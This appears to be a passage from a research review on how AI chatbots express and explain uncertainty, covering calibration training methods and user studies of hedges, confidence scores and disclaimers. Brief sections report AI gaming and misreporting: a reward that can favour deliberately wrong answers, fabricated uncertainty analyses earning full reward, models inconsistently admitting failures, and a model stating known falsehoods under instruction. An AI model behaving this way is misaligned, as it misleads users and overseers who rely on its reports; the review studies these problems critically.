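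But a correlation of 0.10 is very weak. Whether an explanation mentions a word accounts for only about 1% (0.10 squared) of the variation in how much the word changed the entropy. If half the inserted words were influential and explanations mentioned half of all the words, they would mention about 55% of the influential ones and 45% of the others. The real difference is probably smaller, since an explanation has little reason to mention most random adjectives. A voter who reads one CLUE explanation can't conclude that it names the source of the doubt.

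Sun and colleagues also probably overstated the statistical significance of their results. They treated the 7,200 cases as independent, but 12 cases came from each example and probably resembled one another, which would make the p-values too small.

A low score doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, either. The test checks whether the explanation mentions a random word that somebody has just inserted, while the reader wants to know why the model's original answer was uncertain. An explanation could correctly identify the conflict between 5 p.m. and 8 p.m. and still fail because it left out an irrelevant adjective that happened to shift the probabilities. It could also pass by repeating the inserted word without identifying its effect. Sun's thesis notes a more general objection: tests of this kind may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because they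 don't examine whether the same internal process produced the answer and the explanation.

All three models were small, at 9 to 15 billion parameters. Two further tests by Sun and colleagues suggest that this matters. With three pieces of evidence instead of two, Qwen scored 0.08 on HealthVer with plain prompting and 0.13 with CLUE. A model of similar size trained to reason step by step scored 0.12 with plain prompting and 0.18 with CLUE. Its score with plain prompting was higher than any model's CLUE score in the main table. The best current models are far more capable than either and may give more faithful reasons without any help, but these results don't show that they do.

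Twelve participants ranked CLUE's explanations above those from plain prompting, and a later user study tested whether explanations of uncertainty help people judge claims. Readers see only the explanation, not what made the model uncertain, so neither study can measure whether the explanation is faithful.

### Training a model to explain its doubts

CLUE leaves the model unchanged, whereas SaySelf, a method from Xu and colleagues, trains the model to state its doubts on its own. They asked Mistral-7B, a small model, each of 90,000 questions 100 times and grouped similar responses. They used the share of responses in the group with the correct answer as the model's target confidence for that question. GPT-4 then compared one response from each group and wrote a first-person summary of what the model seemed unsure about.

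One example is a question about the town where the Howard Centre stands. Some sampled responses placed it in Letchworth, founded in 1903, and others in Welwyn Garden City, founded in 1920. The trained model's explanation identified this inconsistency.

After training on these summaries, the model could answer, state its confidence and explain its doubts in a single attempt. A second round of training rewarded high confidence in right answers and penalised it in wrong ones. Average confidence was then 74% on answerable questions and 50% on unanswerable ones, a gap of 24 points. When Xu and colleagues asked the model for its confidence before either round of training, the gap was 10 points.

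Their main calibration score is harder to interpret because, as the paper defines it, it favours overconfidence. The score is the average gap between confidence and outcome on each answer, so lower is better. A model that is right 70% of the time would score 0.42 if it always said it was 70% confident, but 0.30 if it always said 100%.

The evidence on faithfulness is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4 wrote the reasons in the training data by comparing sampled responses and later judged the trained model's reasons in the same way. It gave them 8.3 out of 10 on questions like those in training, compared with 6.5 for the untrained model's. Human ratings agreed closely with GPT-4's, so the scores aren't arbitrary. But they show that the model has learned to predict where its answers would disagree if it answered the same question many times, which is only one way to understand what made it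 uncertain.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward that covers both the answer and the stated confidence. Ordinary training for reasoning models gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing. Their version subtracts a penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model's average reward is 0.36 when it states 60% and 0.20 when it states 100%. In general, the model does best by stating the true chance p. Its average reward is then p², so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

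The method reduced the expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 on questions like those in training, with accuracy about the same as after ordinary training (62.1% compared with 63.0%). On other kinds of question, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. So the model had learned something general about its own reliability, but its percentages were still quite inaccurate on unfamiliar material.

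*Rewarding Doubt*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, instead uses a logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as the stated confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. Damani and colleagues show that this penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers if the training also rewards correctness as theirs does. A model that is right half the time and states 50% confidence would average about −0.19, but it could score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

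Damani and colleagues' model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a percentage. The training reward depends only on the answer and the percentage, so a made-up analysis would receive the same reward as a faithful one if both led to the same percentage. A reader could take the analysis for an explanation of the flag even if it was made up.

### Whether training makes models report their failures

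Training that rewards only right answers also does not determine whether a model will report its own failures. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, varying only the random choices. The model initially had a habit of reporting failed attempts, and the training rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 trained versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but one acknowledged 26% of its failures and another acknowledged 90%.

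Feng and colleagues then took one half-trained model and continued its training ten times with different random choices. In the most extreme case, the rate of acknowledged failures ranged from 11% to 88%. Feng and colleagues suggest that behaviour drifts when training doesn't specify it. The use of a polite opening phrase varied just as widely until they trained the model to include it after one marker and omit it after another. After that training, 19 of 20 versions followed the rule perfectly.

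This suggests that developers should train models directly to report their errors. Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour on failed attempts, although the small models then solved fewer puzzles. They also cite a 2025 paper by Joglekar and colleagues, part of OpenAI's work on "confessions", as an example of giving a model a channel for reports and explicitly rewarding them. Feng and colleagues used models far smaller than today's chatbots, but the practical lesson probably carries over. Two versions of a model can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how often they flag their errors, so a developer has to measure flagging separately for each version.

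Developers say in published documents that models should express uncertainty. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the company assesses honesty as part of whether the model follows its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Honesty here includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Training aims for this but can fall short. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to state something it knows to be false when it judges the harm to be low. A business that builds a chatbot on such a model might therefore be able to make it sound surer than it is.

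## What people do when an AI system flags an answer without a full explanation

When an AI system says "I'm not sure" without giving a reason, people rely on its answer somewhat less. Whether that helps them depends mostly on whether the answer is wrong and whether they have another source to consult.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory or with one quick search. One group could use any sources they liked. The other three could too, but they also saw answers with links from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

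One of the three groups saw answers without hedges. In the other two, a random half of the answers opened with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The hedges were bare labels because they gave no reason for the uncertainty.

| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person flags | Impersonal flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
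| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (out of 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (out of 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (out of 5) | – | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 |

Compared with plain answers, first-person flags significantly reduced people's agreement, confidence and willingness to use the system, and improved their accuracy. Impersonal flags moved agreement, confidence and accuracy in the same direction, but not significantly. The two flagged groups differed significantly only in their willingness to use the system, so the results don't establish that first-person flags work better. Neither kind of flag changed how trustworthy people thought the system was.

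Randomly placed flags improved accuracy by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of flagged answers and 23.0% of unflagged ones. When the AI was wrong, they got 52.0% of flagged questions right and 43.6% of unflagged ones. When it was right, their accuracy was slightly lower on flagged questions (89.2% compared with 92.2%). Impersonal flags had larger effects in both directions, raising accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong and lowering it from 94.8% to 83.1% when it was right.

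The group that saw plain answers got only 33.0% right when the AI was wrong, so first-person flags on some answers may have made people more careful with the others too. That would be the reverse of the implied truth effect. But Kim and colleagues didn't test this difference, and it didn't appear with impersonal flags.

These figures also show why the result may not carry over to a more accurate system. If the first-person flag gains 8.4 points on wrong answers and loses 3.0 on right ones, random flags help only when the system is right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal flags, the limit is about 57%. These limits are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis of eight questions. But most chatbots in use today are right more often than that on everyday questions, so their flags have to fall mainly on wrong answers to help.

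### Flags on the wrong answers

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much the placement of flags matters. They showed 210 people in Britain recordings of a puzzle task in which a person tells an AI system which piece to place. Most participants couldn't see the board. They read the AI's message after each move and decided whether to accept the move or step in. The AI, GPT-4.1, had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

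Some participants saw the original messages, which were often vague. Others saw messages that also described the piece the AI had picked. Two more groups saw these descriptions with a short expression of uncertainty on some moves. For one group, the researchers added it to about half of the moves they knew to be wrong. For the other, they added it wherever the entropy of the model's stated beliefs was above a threshold, which is the only one of the two methods a real system could use.

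| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| With description, flags on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| With description, flags from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |

Flags on known errors worked well. The model's own flags didn't, because 69% of the moves they marked were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. If not accepting a move counts as rejecting it, people made the appropriate decision about 56% of the time with descriptions alone, 67% with flags on known errors and 54% with the model's own flags. The difference between 56% and 54% is well within chance, so the model's own flags may have been unhelpful rather than harmful.

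However, people accepted only 49% of the right moves that the model had falsely flagged, while those who saw the same moves without a flag accepted 87%. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson with a similar trade-off, in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more correct answers.

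The plain description expressed no doubt, and people thought the AI sounded just as confident with it as without it. But the description let them compare the piece the AI had picked with the piece the person had asked for, and they accepted far fewer wrong moves and just as many right ones.

### The reasons people supply for themselves

Readers who see a bare flag may think of a reason for it themselves. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 participants who had seen flags why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Most (102) thought it couldn't answer that particular question, for instance because it had found nothing or conflicting information. Ten thought the question was inherently hard. A few thought the system wanted to seem more human, protect its credibility or avoid liability, or that it had rules about giving medical advice.

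The wording of the flag affected these guesses. Of those who saw first-person flags, 20.7% blamed the AI's limits, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal flags were more likely to blame unreliable sources or a hard question (51.5% compared with 41.3%).

None of these was the real reason, because the researchers had added the flags at random. But a guess can affect what the reader does. The voter who sees "I'm not sure, but the polls close at 5 p.m." will probably call the election office if she guesses that two web pages disagree. If she thinks the company's lawyers asked for the warning, she may ignore it. A flag with an explanation would at least replace her guess with a reason the developer has some control over.

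### Wording and language

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people's reliance on an answer varied greatly with its opening phrase. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% that began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". The ranking of the phrases in the middle is less believable, with "I'm pretty sure it's" at 52% and "I'm pretty confident it's" at 84%. These percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase.

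The same phrase can also mean different things in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up. The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used strongly confident wording, and multiplied that error rate by the rate at which participants relied on the AI.

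| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on confident wording | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Both (product) | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary speech than English speakers do, and GPT-4o also hedges more in Japanese, where 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones. But the same people relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, presumably because hedges are so common in Japanese that readers are less likely to take them as warnings. Developers therefore can't assume that a translated flag will work as well as the original.

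The product in the last row is the risk for confidently worded answers only. GPT-4o used confident wording less often in Japanese, so Japanese readers may not see a higher total number of confidently worded errors. The two rates also come from different tasks, because Rathi and colleagues measured the model's errors on exam questions.

They also note that people rely even more on answers with no indication of confidence than on confidently worded ones. People therefore seem to assume that a chatbot that never flags its answers is sure of all of them.

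### How much of the model's confidence reaches the reader

A model's probabilities often give a useful estimate of whether its answer is right, but readers usually see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information readers miss. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, along with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

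People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Their judgments had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions.

In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers in nine styles. Each answer was worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and came with no explanation, a short one or a long one. "Not sure" lowered people's confidence in the answer considerably. Averaged over the three levels, people were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and more confident still with a long one. The explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which is no real difference.

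So adding text to a flag can weaken it. But the study didn't quite test explanations of doubt, because the researchers had told the models how sure to sound, whatever their actual confidence, and the explanations often argued for the answer. In one example, the model wrote that it was "not completely sure" that two colliding carts would have the same velocity, then concluded that they would.

Steyvers and colleagues next kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's real confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot could achieve something similar by matching its wording to its probabilities.

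But people's answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because they usually knew too little to improve on the model. Across these experiments, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Flags are of limited use to people who have no way to find a better answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who doubted an answer could search the internet, and there the flags did improve accuracy.

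### What people think "85% confident" means

People disagree about what a chatbot's confidence percentage measures, even though it looks more precise than "fairly sure". In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who regularly used AI. The interviewees saw designs in which a chatbot answered questions about a medication and gave its confidence as a label, a percentage or a phrase.

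Some interviewees thought "85% confident" meant the answer had an 85% chance of being right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or 85% of it came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Only the first interpretation matches what calibration measures. A voter who accepts it knows that about one in seven such answers is wrong, but a voter who thinks the chatbot has already checked has no reason to call the election office.

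Most of the eight people preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed exact, though some found the percentages vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. Many also wanted to see sources. They treated a confidence rating mainly as a hint about how much checking to do themselves.

A survey of 1,000 American AI users two months later found wide support for flags in principle. 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, and 59% said so even for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways people checked answers. They mostly searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot provided.

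### Labels, percentages, bubbles and sources compared

Warren and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and it came with one of the following:

- no indicator
- a label saying high or low confidence
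- a percentage (85% or 30%)
- the same high or low rating in a more prominent chat bubble
- source icons
- source icons and a sentence implying high or low confidence

The confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was right. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

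On average, people rated the accuracy of answers flagged as high-confidence at 3.77 and those flagged as low-confidence at 3.62, a small difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. But right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so the made-up flags affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

The format mattered even less. Labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, although the interviewees preferred numbers. No other difference in trust between formats was significant. The ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator. Warren and colleagues write that confidence indicators seemed less effective for the medical question, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level.

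The differences between formats disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell most when the indicator had shown confidence in a wrong answer, probably in part because people had trusted those answers more to begin with.

Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should therefore lean towards stating low confidence. This might protect a chatbot's reputation, but it would also put more flags on right answers, which can do harm, as the results of Poelitz and colleagues show. The participants in the Warren experiment had nothing to decide and no reason to check anything, so their ratings can't show whether a cautious flag would have helped them.

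### A brief reason among the source icons

One of these formats gave a short reason when confidence was low, in a sentence beside the source icons. For the plant advice, the reason was "Not many sources list these same instructions", along with an instruction to double-check. For the drug dose, it was that not all the sources agreed. For the physics answer, it was possible disagreement among mathematicians, which is implausible for Newton's second law.

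This format scored highest when participants rated whether the chatbot gave them enough information to judge the answer's accuracy. It got 3.50 out of 5, significantly more than the bubble's 3.34. It had no significant advantage in trust over any other format.

It is unclear whether the reason led to the higher score, because this format also had source icons and sometimes advice to double-check, which the bubble lacked. The closest comparison is with source icons alone, and Warren and colleagues report no significant difference between the two. Even that comparison combines the effect of stating a level of confidence with the effect of explaining it. To isolate the effect of the reason, they would have had to show the same icons with "I'm not sure about this" to some people and "I'm not sure about this because few sources agree" to others.

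The averages also combine high-confidence and low-confidence sentences. The high-confidence sentences gave reasons too, such as agreement among plant experts. A convincing reason for confidence should raise trust in the chatbot's answers and a convincing reason for doubt should lower it, so the two effects could cancel out. The lack of an overall gain in trust is therefore weak evidence that the reasons had no effect.

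### Disclaimers that never change

In every version of the drug question, including the one with no indicator, the chatbot told the user to consult a healthcare professional. Participants rated the medical answers as slightly less accurate than the others. The disclaimer may have contributed, or people may be warier about medicine. No group saw the answer without the disclaimer, so the two explanations can't be separated.

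Real conversations offer some evidence on whether people act on such remarks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify how users replied to about 369,000 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of cases. Both were more common, relative to simply carrying on, after answers with a disclaimer. The association with expressions of uncertainty was in the same direction but small, with the ratio of requests for support to acceptances 10% higher and the ratio of objections to acceptances 4% higher.

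These are only correlations, and chatbots probably hedge more on questions where users would have had doubts anyway. Biswas and Lin also couldn't see whether anyone checked an answer outside the conversation. Within it, users often had little to check, since only 1.3% of the answers contained a web address, though about 32% appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority.

The disclaimers in that study were part of particular answers. Many chatbots also print a fixed line, such as "can make mistakes", under everything they write. None of the experiments in this section varied that line, but it probably has little effect. It appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. Most people also already know that chatbots make mistakes, since 81% of those surveyed by Warren and colleagues had noticed a chatbot make one in the previous month.

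People are more likely to stop reading a warning that never changes than to heed it. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment suspected that even hedges on particular answers were there to avoid liability, and an unchanging warning gives people more reason to think so. If people did heed it, it would probably make them doubt right answers too, like the general advice that Clayton and colleagues tested.

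## What changes when the AI system says why it is unsure

When an AI system flags an answer as unreliable without saying why, people have to guess the reason. A stated reason could show them what to check, or make them feel they don't need to check anything. Few experiments test this directly, because most research on AI explanations gives people reasons for the answer rather than reasons to doubt it.

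Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, came close to a direct test. They recruited 208 native English speakers from six countries and asked them to imagine that their job was to publish verdicts on claims. Each person saw eight claims. For each, an AI system predicted whether it was true or false and gave a percentage certainty score. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research. They could click to open either of the two short documents the system had based its prediction on.

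Everyone saw the score, but the text below it depended on the group:

- about a third of participants read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the score, which amounts to a bare self-flag when the score is low
- about a third read reasons for the system's certainty or uncertainty
- about a third read reasons for the verdict

The system was right about four claims and wrong about four. Half of the right predictions and half of the wrong ones had a score above 50%, so the score was unrelated to whether a prediction was right, like the random flags in the "I'm not sure, but" experiment.

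### The windmill example

One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as it took to build. The system predicted "false" with 31% certainty. It calculated this figure from entropy, so it was not the chance that the prediction was right, though many participants probably read it that way.

People in the uncertainty group read three reasons for this score, which the researchers had generated with CLUE, the method that looks for agreements and conflicts in the evidence:

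1. The first document denied that a professor had said this about windmills. This contradicted the claim and made the system more certain.
2. The words "will 'never generate' the energy invested" in the same document matched the claim and made the system less certain.
3. The words "expended to" matched "invested in building" in the claim and made the system less certain.

The second reason is a misreading, because the quoted words come from a sentence that denies the professor said them. The last reason only matches two phrases with similar meanings, which is irrelevant to whether the claim is true.

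The explanation left out a better reason for doubt. According to the first document, a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it, so the claim is literally true of some windmills. People who read the reasons for the verdict did see this passage, which was quoted before the conclusion that the claim left out important context.

For at least three of the eight claims, the reasons conflicted with the score. The system was only 35% certain that a scone can contain a third of a person's recommended daily calories, but all three reasons were for being more certain. It was 73% certain that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics and 78% certain that Lagan Valley is not one of the least wooded areas in Northern Ireland, but all three reasons for each claim were for being less certain.

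The reasons were a better guide than the score in these cases, because the system was right about the scone and wrong about the tea bags and Lagan Valley. But the reasons didn't explain the score, and a reader couldn't know which of the two to believe. One participant found the system very helpful for some claims but "very contradictory and confused" for others.

### Reliance on right and wrong predictions

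| | Score only | Reasons for the uncertainty | Reasons for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction (all claims) | 54.2% | 51.8% | 57.8% |
| Used it when it was right | 72.8% | 71.4% | 76.1% |
| Used it when it was wrong | 35.5% | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| Used it when certainty was above 50% | 64.5% | 57.9% | 65.6% |
| Used it when certainty was below 50% | 43.8% | 45.7% | 50.0% |

The kind of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the predictions (p = 0.164). It also made no significant difference to overreliance (p = 0.307), according to the published version of the paper, which Sun reprints in her thesis. People made an appropriate decision, meaning they used a right prediction or declined a wrong one, about 69% of the time with the score alone, 70% with reasons for the uncertainty and 68% with reasons for the verdict.

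The reasons for uncertainty also changed little for low-certainty predictions, which are the closest to flagged answers. People used 45.7% of these predictions when they saw the reasons and 43.8% when they did not.

People did respond to the score. Those who saw only the score used high-certainty predictions about 21 percentage points more often than low-certainty ones. Among those who also read reasons for the uncertainty, the gap was about 12 points. The difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. If it is real, people may have followed the reasons when these conflicted with the score.

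The experiment by Warren and colleagues could easily have missed a useful effect, because it had enough participants to detect a medium-sized difference but not a small one. Based on their published statistics, the margin of error for comparing overreliance between two groups is about plus or minus 9 points. Adding reasons for the uncertainty might therefore reduce the use of wrong predictions by as much as 13 points or increase it by as much as 6. In the "I'm not sure, but" experiment, adding a first-person flag reduced agreement with the AI by about 6 points. If adding a reason to a flag has an effect of about that size, this experiment would probably have missed it.

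The quality of the reasons is another limitation. The researchers edited some explanations by hand, for example when the model had failed to mention the score, so a real system's explanations would have been less tidy. Even the edited versions included the misreading in the windmill example. We can therefore learn little from the result about how people would respond to a clear and accurate reason for doubt.

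### Reasons for the answer and reasons to doubt it

People who read reasons for the verdict overrelied the most, but the difference was not significant. A more sensitive experiment suggests that reasons of this kind do make people accept more errors. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each participant saw answers with and without explanations, and with and without clickable sources, so the researchers could compare the same person's behaviour across conditions.

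Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them less likely to accept wrong answers and more likely to accept right ones, though not by as much as explanations did.

The explanations in this experiment supported Theta's answer, but a few contradicted themselves. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. The researchers had noticed the same response in a preliminary study, in which 16 people answered questions with ChatGPT. In one answer, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted them twice.

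An inconsistency of this kind can help the reader in the same way as a warning that gives a reason, because it shows where the answer may be wrong. If a chatbot tells the voter that the polls close at 5 p.m. and then mentions a page that lists 8 p.m., she has a reason to call the election office, even if the chatbot expresses no doubt. However, only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency. These inconsistencies arose naturally and were not added at random, so the three answers may also have been less convincing in other ways.

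Asking a chatbot why it might be wrong may not help much. In the preliminary study, participants answered each question once and then tried again with follow-up prompts. The suggested prompts included asking how confident ChatGPT was and why its answer might be wrong. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. They could also choose other prompts, such as asking for a simpler explanation, so the study can't isolate the effect of asking for reasons to doubt.

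Other research suggests that reasons for an answer add less than people think. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that explanations made people more confident but no more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanations encouraged people to accept an AI's recommendations but did not improve their performance more than confidence scores did. The content of an explanation still matters. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that the AI's confidence was a weak predictor of whether people switched their answers, and that its effect depended substantially on the quality of the explanation.

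Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations may not increase overreliance when people can also see the evidence. Their results are compatible with this, but every participant had access to the documents, so they can't show that the documents made the difference. The margin of error is also so wide that explanations may have increased overreliance, as they did in Kim and colleagues' study.

### Fewer people opened the evidence

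The clearest effect of giving reasons was that people checked the documents less. Of the people who saw only the score, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% of those who read reasons for the uncertainty (p = 0.001) and 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict (p = 0.003). Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document.

People may have read less because the explanations quoted the documents, so they could notice a mistake without clicking further. For the tea bags, one of the reasons for uncertainty quoted "Yes, but not all tea bags", which is enough to reject a claim about all of them. One participant wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." People also reported using the evidence about as often when they saw reasons for the uncertainty (65% of decisions) as when they saw only the score (68%), perhaps because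 some counted the quotations as evidence.

But a quotation can't fully replace the document. Someone who read only the reasons for uncertainty about the windmill would have missed the sentence about badly placed windmills. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotations in an explanation could mislead people, and that this would be harder to notice in longer documents.

The reasons seem to have informed people in this experiment, because those who read them opened fewer documents and made about equally good decisions. That result depended on the quotations containing what people needed. If a system misquoted its sources, people who checked this little would probably accept more errors. Researchers could test this by putting a false quotation into some of the explanations and counting how many people open the document and notice.

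Giving reasons for the uncertainty didn't make people significantly less likely to choose "do more research". People chose it for 48% of claims when they saw reasons and 46% when they saw the score alone. However, nobody had to do the research, so choosing it took no extra effort. It was also the only option for people who had already decided that the prediction was wrong.

The effort of checking may explain why the reasons made so little difference to decisions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task and its explanation against the benefit of getting the answer right. In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was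 at stake.

On this view, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes a mistake much easier to find. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, mistakes were already fairly easy to find, because the documents were short and one click away. An explanation could save people some reading but reveal little that they would otherwise have missed.

Most chatbot users have to do more work to check an answer, and they check less. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10% to 28% of people followed links to outside sources. A reason that shows these users what to check could make more difference. If the chatbot tells the voter that two county pages list different closing times, she doesn't have to find the conflict herself. But people who rarely open a source also rarely discover that a reason is wrong, so a misleading reason could also do more harm.

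### Whether a reason for doubt raises trust in the system

After the eight claims, participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues rated their trust in the AI system on ten questions, for a total between 10 and 50. The average total was 32.0 with the score alone, 33.4 with reasons for the uncertainty and 33.9 with reasons for the verdict. The differences were not significant (p = 0.40). The paper gives an F statistic of 0.091, which doesn't fit that p-value, but 0.91 would, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.

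People nevertheless thought the reasons were useful. On a five-point scale of how much the explanation helped them judge the system's reliability, they gave the reasons for uncertainty 3.80 and the sentence that only repeated the score 3.32. A developer who asked users only whether the explanations were helpful might conclude that they improved decisions, when there was no sign that they did.

The paper also reports correlations between trust and reliance, but they contradict each other. Across all participants, people who trusted the system more used its predictions more often, with a correlation of 0.425. Within each of the three groups, however, the reported correlation is negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Three negative correlations can combine into a positive one only if the groups' averages differ a lot, and these barely differed, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. The published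 version repeats both sets and renames trust "subjective reliance", so neither is safe to use.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) did find that people trust a system more when they learn why it might make mistakes. Students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had learned why it might make mistakes. Students who knew why trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

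The two experiments may have produced different results because the students in the older one had watched the aid fail. An explanation could make those failures seem understandable and perhaps avoidable. Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment could spot mistakes by reading the documents, but they got no feedback on which predictions were wrong, so they knew of fewer failures to excuse. Also, the explanation in the older experiment described the aid's general weaknesses, so it was closer to a process reason, whereas Warren and colleagues tested item reasons.

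Regular chatbot users are more like the students, because most of them have already caught a chatbot making a mistake. They might forgive a chatbot more readily if it explains its doubts well. Forgiving it would be justified if the explanation helped them predict when it will be wrong, but the students' trust rose even when it shouldn't have.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) also found a rise in trust in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, which tested explanations of how a model's confidence would change if the facts were different. For example, a model might be 57.8% confident that a man earns less than $50,000, but 30.1% confident if he were a manager instead of a service worker. In two experiments with 90 people each, those who saw such explanations trusted the model more than those who did not, and were better at predicting which of three people the model would be most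 confident about.

But the comparison group saw no confidence scores, so the gain could have come from the scores, the explanations or both. Le and colleagues also didn't test whether people relied on the model more when it was right, so the extra trust may not have been deserved.

### A small test with doctors

A good explanation of why a model is unsure can help a doctor decide what to ask next. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) describes a 71-year-old smoker whom a model wrongly predicted to have lung cancer. The model's uncertainty was high, at 0.916, and just over half of it (0.48) came from the entry "Smoker: yes". An oncologist who saw this pointed out that doctors would also need to know how much the man smoked.

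Their method produces the reason by calculation, without asking a language model to write it. It compresses a patient's data, tries to rebuild each item from the compressed version, and adds up the errors:

uncertainty = Σ |x − x̂| × w

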